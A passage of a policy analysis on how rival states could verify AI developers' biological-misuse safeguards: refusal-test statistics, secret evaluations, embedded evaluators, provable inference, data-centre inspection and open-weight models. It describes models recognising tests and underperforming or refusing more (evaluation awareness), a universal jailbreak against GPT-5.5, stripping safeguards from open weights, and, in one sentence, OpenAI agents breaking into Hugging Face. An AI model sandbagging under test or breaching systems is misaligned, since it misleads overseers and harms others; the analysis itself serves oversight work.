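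The models had often given these participants bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Their analysis cannot show that the other participants would have succeeded with better advice, but it gives good reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. It also supports Brent and McKelvey (2025). Their paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argues that safety assessments may create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

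A trial like this is too slow to decide whether a developer may release each new model. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last session, and two important models came out before the participants had finished. In a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, Jasper Götting of SecureBio said that detecting a jump in biological capability would typically require "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". States could instead run a large trial every year or two and use it to judge which cheaper tests predict laboratory results. The pass mark in the illustrative rule would then apply to those tests.

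### How many clean tests are enough

The illustrative rule also requires testing the safeguards, which is different from testing what the model can do without them. The simplest method is to send the model dangerous requests and count how many it refuses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports such a test on 52 models. Refusal rates ranged from under 10% of dangerous requests to almost 100%, and even the small shortfall at the top of that range matters a lot for a rule.

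Suppose a safeguard fails on a fraction p of dangerous requests, and a tester sends n of these requests, chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. When p is small, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

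After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is therefore about 1%. Lowering it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. A smaller test can't distinguish good safeguards from excellent ones. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass all 300 tests about 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would do so about 97% of the time. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, so the parties would also need to decide in advance whether one failure is enough for the safeguard to fail the test.

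Software can send tens of thousands of requests, but the requests have to be independent. Thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions would give much less information than the formula assumes. Someone must also judge whether each answer is harmful, and biologists would need to judge the borderline ones.

The bigger problem is that an attacker does not choose requests at random. The calculation gives an average failure rate over a particular population of requests, but an attacker looks for the exceptions, learns from each refusal and can reuse whatever works. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 requests, even someone sending 10,000 random requests would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who searches intelligently could need far fewer. A safeguard with a very low average failure rate can therefore still have a weakness that a determined person could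 find in an afternoon.

A rule would therefore need a second measure, based on effort. For example, it could require that a team of a given size and skill, working for a given number of hours with an ordinary customer's access, finds no reliable way past the safeguards. This would establish the minimum effort an attack required on the test date, but a new technique could invalidate that result the next day. States could easily disagree about whether the team was good enough, or whether a team paid by the developer's government had really tried. RAND's Steph Guerra says people should always assume that there are ways around any single safeguard, which suggests that a rule should require attacks to take a lot of effort rather than require an unbreakable filter.

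### Tests that must stay secret, and models that recognise them

A good test of dangerous knowledge has to contain some of that knowledge. A question that separates a competent weapon-builder from an amateur is useful to the amateur, particularly with the answer attached. Publishing the test can also make its scores unreliable, because developers may train later models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and those models can then score well from memory.

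Evaluators therefore keep their most sensitive material private, but a rival state has little reason to trust a score on a test it has never seen. It could suspect that the questions were too easy, or that the other side had left out abilities that its own companies' models have. Sharing the questions would create a further risk for governments, because a list of what a country's biodefence specialists consider most dangerous could reveal what they know and where the country is vulnerable.

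Safe proxies get around part of this. INHR's endorsers recommend them, and both sides could inspect the tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, because the researchers published the success criteria. The two sides could still disagree about whether success with a proxy predicts success with the real thing, and nobody should run the experiment needed to find out.

Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Models have remarked in their written reasoning that a request looks like a test. Such a model could appear safer than it is if it then answers less well than it can in a capability test, or refuses more often than usual in a safeguard test. Thousands of extra requests would not correct the safeguard result, because the 3/n calculation assumes that the safeguard works the same way in the test as in use.

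Rivals would worry that a developer had deliberately made its model behave more safely during tests. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully applied the pollution controls only then. Testers can make their requests resemble those of real users, keep the timing of tests secret and compare the results with monitoring of actual use. These precautions help, but more realistic dangerous requests are likely to contain more hazardous knowledge. A rule would also have to require proof that the tested model is the one in use.

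### Who runs the test and what they report

Independent testing before release already happens on a small scale. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026, with biological content filtering switched off. SecureBio (2026) says it is also developing biological evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office and has a similar contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Shared tests would make American and European results easier to compare. But China could reasonably object to an American evaluator that works for the US government.

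China has its own evaluators. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes a platform run by Concordia AI that covers biological risks and tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. So a Chinese organisation can already test American models to some extent. But testing a product on sale is very different from having a week with an unreleased version and its filters off, and neither government is likely to give a rival's testers that access readily. Each country might find it more acceptable to test its own companies' models by agreed methods and exchange the reports.

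Those reports would have to contain more than a score. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) points out that a result applies to a particular system tested under a particular procedure. For example, changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter its score, and evaluators do not always report the setting. The score also depends on the tools the model could use, the safeguards in place and how hard the testers tried to bring out its best performance. A low score helps rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive enough to detect it and the testers tried hard enough to elicit it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, has published guidance for third-party testers that covers elicitation.

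NTI and Concordia AI set up the working group to make such results comparable across borders, with technical input from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. That list does not include Russia or India, although experts from both countries took part in INHR's dialogue. Participants join by invitation, the organisers do not publish their names, and nobody may attribute remarks to a person or organisation.

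The group plans to produce a research agenda, a common classification of evaluations and a shared reporting template. It also plans an exercise in which participants apply the same finding to decisions about safeguards and release. The exercise could be the most useful of these for diplomats because it is meant to show whether people disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or how much risk to accept. NTI also promises a "minimum reporting baseline" in its launch notice. So far, the group appears to have published its work programme but none of these products.

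Even a complete set of products would not amount to verification, because the group will not test or certify individual models or audit companies' safety policies. Its guidance will also be voluntary. Members may discuss only information already lawfully public, which excludes private test questions and unpublished results. This restriction probably makes it possible for Chinese and American evaluators to meet at all, but it also means they could agree on how to report a private test without learning whether the test is any good.

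### What follows a bad result

A remedy could be stronger safeguards, access for vetted users only, closer monitoring or a delay. Developers already choose among these after their own tests. Under a binding rule, governments would argue over who chooses, since a delay costs a company sales and could let a foreign competitor overtake it. A state might also suspect that a rival is calling for more tests mainly to slow down the state's own companies.

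The rule would also have to assign the burden of proof. Companies have sometimes acted without firm evidence of danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it described them as "a precautionary and provisional action", as Ho and Berg (2025) note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. A government could write that caution into law by restricting any model whose developer cannot show that it falls below the threshold, or it could restrict only models that testers have shown to be above it.

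With evidence as uncertain as Hong and colleagues', the outcome would depend on who had to prove their case. Suppose the parties applied the threshold of a doubled success rate to the estimate of 1.42. If testers had to prove that the models crossed the threshold, the developers could release them, because the interval includes 1, or no effect. If the developers had to prove that the models stayed below it, they could not release them, because the interval extends to 2.62.

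## Checking safeguards on models that companies host

If two rival states agreed on a rule of this kind, each would need evidence that the other's companies were following it, even though the models run on servers that the other side controls. Each state would want to know that the model offered to the public is the one that testers examined, that the promised safeguards work for everyone who should be subject to them, and that nobody is running another copy without those safeguards.

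Two reports describe how states could check claims like these. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six "layers" of verification: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence gathering. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) cover similar methods and assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. Both reports deal mainly with the large computing clusters behind the most powerful models. A state concerned about biological safeguards would probably start with something simpler.

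### Reading the documents and using the product

The least intrusive method is to read what the company publishes about its models, such as system cards and risk reports. This costs almost nothing and requires no permission. Publication also puts the company's claims on record, so later evidence can contradict them. But the company decides what to include. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* found that OpenAI described some of its methods for acquiring training data but left the exact methods unclear.

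A detailed document can also contain a weak argument. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, which was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few participants and poorly designed questions. The review did not concern biology, but a foreign government reading a biological risk assessment would also have to judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, usually without METR's expertise or contacts.

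An inspector can learn more by opening an account and sending the model dangerous requests. This tests the service that customers use, and the company can't easily prepare for it if the inspector looks like any other customer. Concordia AI's monitoring platform already tests American models from outside.

However, the inspector sees the combined effect of all the safeguards on one account. A refusal could come from the model's training, a separate filter or a restriction on that user, and another customer might get a different answer. An inspector who sends hundreds of dangerous biology questions also looks like the kind of user that monitoring is supposed to catch. Banning the account is good evidence that the monitoring works, but it ends the test. A company that wanted to cheat could try to recognise inspectors by their payment details or network addresses and apply stricter filters to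 them.

Some governments get more help from the company. From May 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 every week, using tools that OpenAI does not release to the public, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This is probably the closest existing precedent for checking biological safeguards across borders, since a government body examined a foreign company's product. But Britain is a close US ally, and OpenAI took part voluntarily.

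Even testers with this kind of access may be unable to check the version that a company releases. In April 2026 the same institute spent six hours attacking the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets round a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration to confirm this, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An ally with unusual access therefore had to take the company's word, and a rival would have even less evidence.

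### Evaluators inside the company

Outside reviewers have traditionally depended on whatever a company chose to send them. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, it received unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further by admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

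Anthropic was the first company to start giving this access, to a team from METR, and announced it in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. The team has six members, who have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what they cover. The team has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

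METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's general safety practices without permission, but the terms for biology are much weaker. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest of the company's three tiers of access. Evaluators in this tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

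OpenAI followed a month later with a more limited programme. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from the assessors for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and that it selects the employees they can speak to. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they may say so. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet the September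 promise.

Critics also point out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The initial assessments focus on whether models behave as intended during training and internal use, not on whether the public service blocks help with a biological weapon.

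These programmes could give a foreign state some assurance, because METR's reputation depends on its honesty and a company that has invited six critical outsiders into its offices will find it harder to hide carelessness. But both companies chose their own evaluators and entered the arrangements voluntarily. Some evaluators also have other business with the company they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it.

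The bigger weakness, from Beijing's point of view, is that these programmes are not designed to detect a company and its government cheating together. Evaluators work under contract to the company, and the US government could presumably order the company to keep some activities secret. A rival government could therefore treat a favourable METR report as useful evidence that a company has not been negligent, but it would need other evidence to rule out deliberate deception. Washington would also get nothing comparable in return, because the September pledges cover only American companies.

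### Proving that the tested model is the one in service

Cryptography offers a way to check one important fact without trusting the company. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a research prototype for proving which model wrote a reply. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to slow the pace of AI development. They could also link a safety test to the product that the public uses, as follows:

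1. The developer computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and gives it to both governments. Changing the weights would change the fingerprint, but nobody can use the fingerprint to reconstruct them.
2. The inspector sends the model its test requests. For each reply, the developer supplies a proof that the fingerprinted model produced it. Otherwise, the developer could substitute a more cautious model for the test.
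3. The model passes, and both governments record its fingerprint as approved.
4. Six months later, the inspector uses an ordinary account to send new requests and asks for proofs of the replies. If the proofs match the approved fingerprint, the tested weights produced those replies.

The proofs are zkSNARKs, a type of proof that is short, quick to check and reveals nothing about the secret weights. The researchers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), preparing the model takes about 39 minutes, and one preparation covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 19 megabytes. An inspector can check it in 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24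 threads.

Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much work per chip as running the model with standard software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. But inspectors could ask for proof of only one reply in 1,000, which would add roughly 7–9% to the normal load. With 300 randomly chosen replies, they would have about a 95% chance of catching a company that used a different model for 1% of its replies. The sample would have to come from all customers, because inspectors who checked only their own accounts would learn only what the company served to them. Looking at other people's conversations would raise privacy problems, though.

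The technology has improved quickly. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the leading zero-knowledge method as thousands of times slower than running a model normally. An earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve, at about 110 tokens per second, would take around nine seconds. A start-up called Attestable announced a rival system in August with a longer limit of about 16,000 tokens, but the company labels its results as early and from a single chip, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*.

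FlashProve is far from ready for use in an agreement. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, far fewer than a typical long conversation contains. Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match exactly. It describes the code as an unmaintained research artefact and has not announced any plan to use it in Claude.

False alarms could be a more serious problem for diplomats. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks its highest-scoring next token. Commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers differently, and often add randomness. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version, and none matched that version's preferred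 token at every position. An honest company could therefore fail an exact check. The parties could allow small differences, but a dishonest company could then try to hide changes within that margin. A company may also have an innocent reason to update its model, so a failed match should lead to an inquiry before anyone treats it as a breach.

Two other approaches take less computation but require more trust. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records a compact fingerprint of the intermediate numbers a model produces while writing a reply. A checker then reruns the model and compares the numbers, so a foreign inspector would need the weights, or access to a machine that holds them and that both sides trust.

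The other approach relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only approved code. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, about what it is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest using such chips to let a rival's test run on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Attestation could also cover the filter software around the model. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not resist an attack by a well-resourced state, and China would have reason to doubt a statement signed by an American company's chip. FlashProve has an advantage here because anyone can inspect its published verification code or write their own.

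### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint of the weights covers only part of a hosted service. If the company changes another part, the inspector could receive a valid proof even though the model's safeguards no longer work.

| What the company does after the test | Does the fingerprint still match? | What could reveal the change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model to refuse fewer requests | No | A proof of any reply from the new version |
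| Gives a different model to some customers | Only for the other customers | Proofs from a wide range of accounts |
| Switches off the biological filter for everyone | Yes | Test requests from an ordinary account |
| Exempts selected customers from the filter | Yes | Access records, auditors or staff |
| Runs an undeclared copy elsewhere | Yes, on the declared service | Data-centre inspection, staff or intelligence |

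A developer could also publish a fingerprint of each filter and prove that every request had passed through it. But developers need to change their filters quickly when someone finds a way around them, and requiring a new inspection for each change would leave known holes open for longer. A workable rule would probably let developers update filters freely as long as they logged each change, and let inspectors test the current version without warning.

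Exemptions are harder to check because many are legitimate, such as exemptions for vetted researchers and for evaluators who test a model with its filters off. Governments also get special versions. The biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes Claude Fable, which Anthropic offers to the public, as much more restricted than Mythos, the version available to the US government. Some exemptions are mistakes. Anthropic's filters did not cover its contractors' chats for 11 months, and a check of the model's weights during that time would not have revealed this gap.

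Inspectors cannot find customers who are exempt from a company's filters by opening ordinary accounts. The company would have to disclose how many accounts have exemptions, who approved them and which filters they avoid, and an auditor would have to compare this list with the system that controls access. The auditor might not need the customers' names. The list could still omit exemptions that are missing from the company's records, unless the auditor could also search for them.

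An undeclared copy is worse still, because copying the weights to another server does not change the declared service. The risk depends on who can use the copy, since terrorists and other non-state actors would need some way to reach it. A company would struggle to hide an unfiltered service sold to thousands of people. It could much more easily hide one used by a few trusted clients or its own staff, but any of them might misuse the copy or let someone steal it.

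### Inspecting the data centre

Inspectors could look for undeclared copies by visiting the data centres where models run. Scher and Thiergart say these inspections could begin immediately if states allowed access. Inspectors would count the AI chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Over time, they could add the devices that Baker and colleagues propose. Network taps would record data moving between chips so that inspectors could compare it with what the company said it was doing. Power meters and other sensors would help estimate how much computing was done, and a secure facility could rerun some of the declared work to see whether it gave the same results.

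Together, these measures would support "compute accounting", in which the company declares what its chips did, inspectors check part of the declaration, and everyone looks for chip time that the declaration does not account for. The approach makes sense for large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so that states can oversee the most powerful models without intruding on everyone else.

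This scheme is poorly suited to checking safeguards. FlashProve's speed comparison ran ordinary Llama 4 Maverick on eight chips. In a data centre with 10,000 similar chips, inspectors who could account for 99% of the computing would have strong evidence against a huge secret training run. But the remaining 1% would be 100 chips, enough to run 12 unfiltered copies of a model that size. Someone can also disable a filter by changing a setting, which would probably have very little effect on the data centre's power use.

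Scher and Thiergart's favoured idea for limiting training shows the mismatch. They suggest restricting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group cannot take part efficiently in a larger training run. The limit would still let text pass to and from users, so a model running on those chips could help someone plan a biological attack without breaching the limit.

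These methods could still help enforce a rule that every very powerful model must undergo biological testing before wide release, because they could detect a large undeclared model. Checking how companies then run their models requires much closer monitoring. Scher and Thiergart call this difficult, since inspectors would have to know about every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and then watching that data centre closely. They also say that most of the methods in their report need years of research before anyone can use them. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to find ways round the chip-based and external devices until there is substantial progress.

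### Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence

People may be better than machines at revealing that a company has broken its safeguard commitments. If a company exempts a customer from its filters or secretly runs another copy of the model, some employees have to know. An inspector could interview engineers separately and look for inconsistencies, and a whistleblower programme would give staff a protected way to report violations. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. But it is unclear how well these programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

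The first months of embedded evaluation showed how difficult this can be even within one country. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an engineer who contacted a rival government's inspectors would risk much more than a job, since many countries could treat the contact as espionage.

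An agreement would therefore have to make such reports legal in both countries and protect the people who made them. It could also require each government to let inspectors interview staff without a manager present, which METR has proposed for evaluators inside AI companies. Even with these protections, a whistleblower in an authoritarian state would have good reason to doubt that the authorities would honour them. The method would probably work better in the United States than in China, and Washington would likely raise this objection.

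Intelligence agencies can investigate without any agreement by recruiting sources, intercepting communications, breaking into computer systems or opening customer accounts under false names. This could reveal a hidden service that every declared inspection had missed. But an agency that obtains a filter's settings by hacking a company might also be able to steal the model, so the target would see the operation as an attack. Other countries may not believe the evidence, especially if the agency refuses to explain how it got it. Intelligence can help a government decide where to request an inspection, but it is much less useful for proving a breach to other countries.

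### What the host stands to lose

An inspector with better access could take home more valuable information. Model weights are computer files, so a thief who copied them would have the product itself. Details of the architecture, training methods and computing power could help a competitor build something similar. For biological safeguards, a list of what a filter misses would also be useful to an attacker. A company can therefore have honest reasons for secrecy that outsiders can't distinguish from an attempt to hide a violation.

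METR protects confidential information partly by limiting who knows it. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public material to information that only an isolated group may see. Its team inside Anthropic works separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still withholds its model architecture because it fears leaks. FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Using it in its present form would therefore require a developer like Anthropic to show a rival's inspectors its architecture, which Anthropic will not routinely show METR.

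Governments have their own reasons to object, because an inspector who examined customer records or data-centre traffic might learn how soldiers and intelligence officers use AI, or see their questions. Anthropic does not give METR customer data, and defence ministries are unlikely to let foreign officials see their data. States could keep military systems on separate servers and exclude them from inspection. This would fit an agreement aimed at private misuse, because nobody outside the government could use those servers. But a state could also use the exclusion to hide a commercial model, so it would have to declare the separate facilities and show that ordinary customers could not connect to them.

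A compromise could let inspectors get an answer without seeing the information behind it. Nuclear negotiators have worked on similar "information barriers" for checking warheads. For AI, the two sides could build a small computing cluster that both had examined, load the developer's model and filters onto it, and run the inspector's secret test questions. The inspector would receive only the agreed results, and both sides would then erase the cluster. Baker and colleagues list building such trusted clusters among the work states still need to do.

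This could protect both the test and the model, but the inspector would still have to establish that the filters loaded onto the cluster were the same ones customers encountered. For the public service, the inspector could check this by sending unannounced requests from ordinary accounts. For exempted customers, the inspector would need access records from the company's own systems, which the host would be much less willing to share.

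## Openly released models and specialised biological models

Checking a hosted model means checking whoever runs it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people hold. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic could find and ban users whose work might have supported biological weapons partly because it runs Claude as a closed system.

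A promise to maintain safeguards therefore covers little once a model has been openly released. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2, can put filters on its own hosted service, but those filters don't apply when someone runs the weights elsewhere, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Even if China required Z.ai to keep its filters on, and foreign inspectors confirmed that it did, anyone who had downloaded the model could still run it without them.

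### How close open models are to the frontier

Guerra's team at RAND found that the safeguards on several open-weight models were cheap to remove and that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, the most capable available. Guerra does not name the models or give their scores in her account of the study, so it is hard to tell how small the remaining gap was.

Other testers have put the gap at a few months. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead. SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that UK AISI found a lag of four to seven months, though only for cyber capabilities.

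Open models also refuse far less often. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, and every open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology prompts. Better refusal training would stop some casual misuse, but it would do little to stop someone willing to remove it.

The short lag between hosted and open models limits what an agreement on hosted models could achieve. If the lag stays at about four months, even perfect safeguards on every hosted model would keep a new capability from a determined attacker for only about that long, until an open model offered something similar. Governments could use that time to prepare, but an agreement that left out open releases would mostly delay attackers rather than stop them.

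### Biological models mostly have no safeguards

Specialised biological models usually have no safeguards to remove. Villalobos and Atanasov compiled a list of more than 360 biological models, giving priority to recent ones at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact. Fewer than 3% had any of the four kinds of safeguard they looked for: filtered training data, risk evaluations, refusals during use and restrictions on access. Their *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, appears to be the source of the under-3% figure that NTI and others have cited.

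A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026), gives a similar result. Researchers collected about 34,000 candidate papers, then used AI to discard irrelevant ones and extract details from the rest. Of the 1,196 models they identified, only 3.2% had a documented safeguard. That figure includes frontier general-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 95% of which had safeguards. Without them, the share was 1.4%, or roughly 17 models.

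The researchers manually checked every model that appeared to have safeguards, but relied on AI to check most of the others. They may therefore have missed some safeguards, and they could not count any that developers left out of their papers. Even if the true share were several times higher, the great majority of biological models would still have no safeguards.

A biological tool without safeguards is not necessarily dangerous. One that designs a small drug molecule, for example, may not need any, so it is more useful to ask whether developers restrict access to the risky tools. An analysis cited by Chan and colleagues identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. That percentage may represent as few as 8 tools out of 13, but the analysis also found no correlation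 between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could obtain it.

Developers of specialised biological models are also much harder to bring into an agreement than a handful of AI companies. Universities build most of the publicly documented models, many of which are small. The United States and China together account for the majority of the models, which would help a bilateral agreement, but 29% of those with known developers involved organisations from more than one country. A rule that covered only the publication of weights would also leave out training data, which developers shared for 46% of models, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 23% for open weights. Another group could sometimes use the data and a description of the method to train its own version.

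### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Refusal training and data exclusion are safeguards built into a model's weights, so they stay with the weights after release, but they differ in how easily someone can undo them. Data exclusion prevents the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by removing text on dual-use biology from language models' training data and comparing the resulting models with models that had other safeguards. The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for hazardous knowledge but kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text.

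According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), undoing data filtering takes orders of magnitude more computing than undoing safeguards added after training, such as refusal training. In another experiment, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced performance in the excluded subject more in larger models. This is encouraging, although leading open models are far larger.

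Still, the researchers tested attacks only up to 300 million tokens, and a better-funded group could use more. A model can also use information it never learned if a user or a search tool supplies it. So data exclusion makes an attack harder, perhaps much harder, but a government could not treat it as proof that a model will stay harmless.

The evidence is weaker for biological models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. The team that got around Evo 2's exclusion used data from 110 harmful human-infecting viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the altered model gained a modest ability to identify SARS-CoV-2 variants that evade immunity. That ability is far short of designing a dangerous virus, but it shows that the exclusion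 was reversible. How much effort reversal takes, and whether larger biological models resist it better, were still open questions when the study of protein models examined them in October 2026.

Outside inspectors could check a developer's promise to exclude data from training in several ways, though none is complete. If the developer publishes the training data, inspectors can search it for forbidden material, but they still need evidence that the developer used only that dataset. For a small biological model, they could repeat the training and see whether the result behaves the same way, but this would be far too expensive for a frontier chatbot. They can also test the released model on the excluded subjects. If it scores high, they would have good grounds for accusing the developer of breaking its promise, though a low score might only mean that the test was poor.

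### Testing before release, and again afterwards

Developers can't fix an open-weight model after release, so they have more reason to test it thoroughly first. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The further-trained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" threshold.

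This is a better test than checking whether the model refuses, because it assumes that the refusals will be gone. But o3 was a demanding comparison only for a while. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites OpenAI's results on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, where gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model. The best models on that test, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If each developer compares its release only with existing models, every release can pass while the models as a group become more dangerous. An agreement would need a fixed threshold, even if the parties revised it from time to time.

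Few developers test this carefully. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four practices it recommends for them. One family met all four, and most met none. Only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had documented tests for dangerous abilities, and 68% of those were frontier general-purpose models.

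Verification is unusually easy once a model's weights are public. Any government can download a rival's model and test it for as long as it likes, and the developer can't recognise the inspector or substitute a more cautious version. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek in 2025, and Chinese evaluators can examine American open models in the same way. Closed models are harder for outsiders to test. The Next Web reported that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark.

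But by the time a rival has tested the model, everyone else may have tested it too, and other developers may have built on it. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey, 253 were modified versions of earlier ones, including 58 based on the ESM-2 family of protein models. A government that discovered a dangerous ability in a popular base model could ask websites to remove the model, but it could not retrieve private copies or undo what people had already made from them.

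A useful rule would therefore have to apply before release. For example, a developer could send the other parties its test results and a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights 60 days before publication, and a laboratory that both sides trusted could test a copy in the meantime. After publication, anyone could compute the fingerprint of the downloaded files to check that they matched the declared model, and rivals could repeat the tests. These checks would probably expose a false report, so a developer that expects to release more models would have a reason to be honest. The rule would not stop a developer from publishing anonymously or a thief from leaking a closed model's weights.

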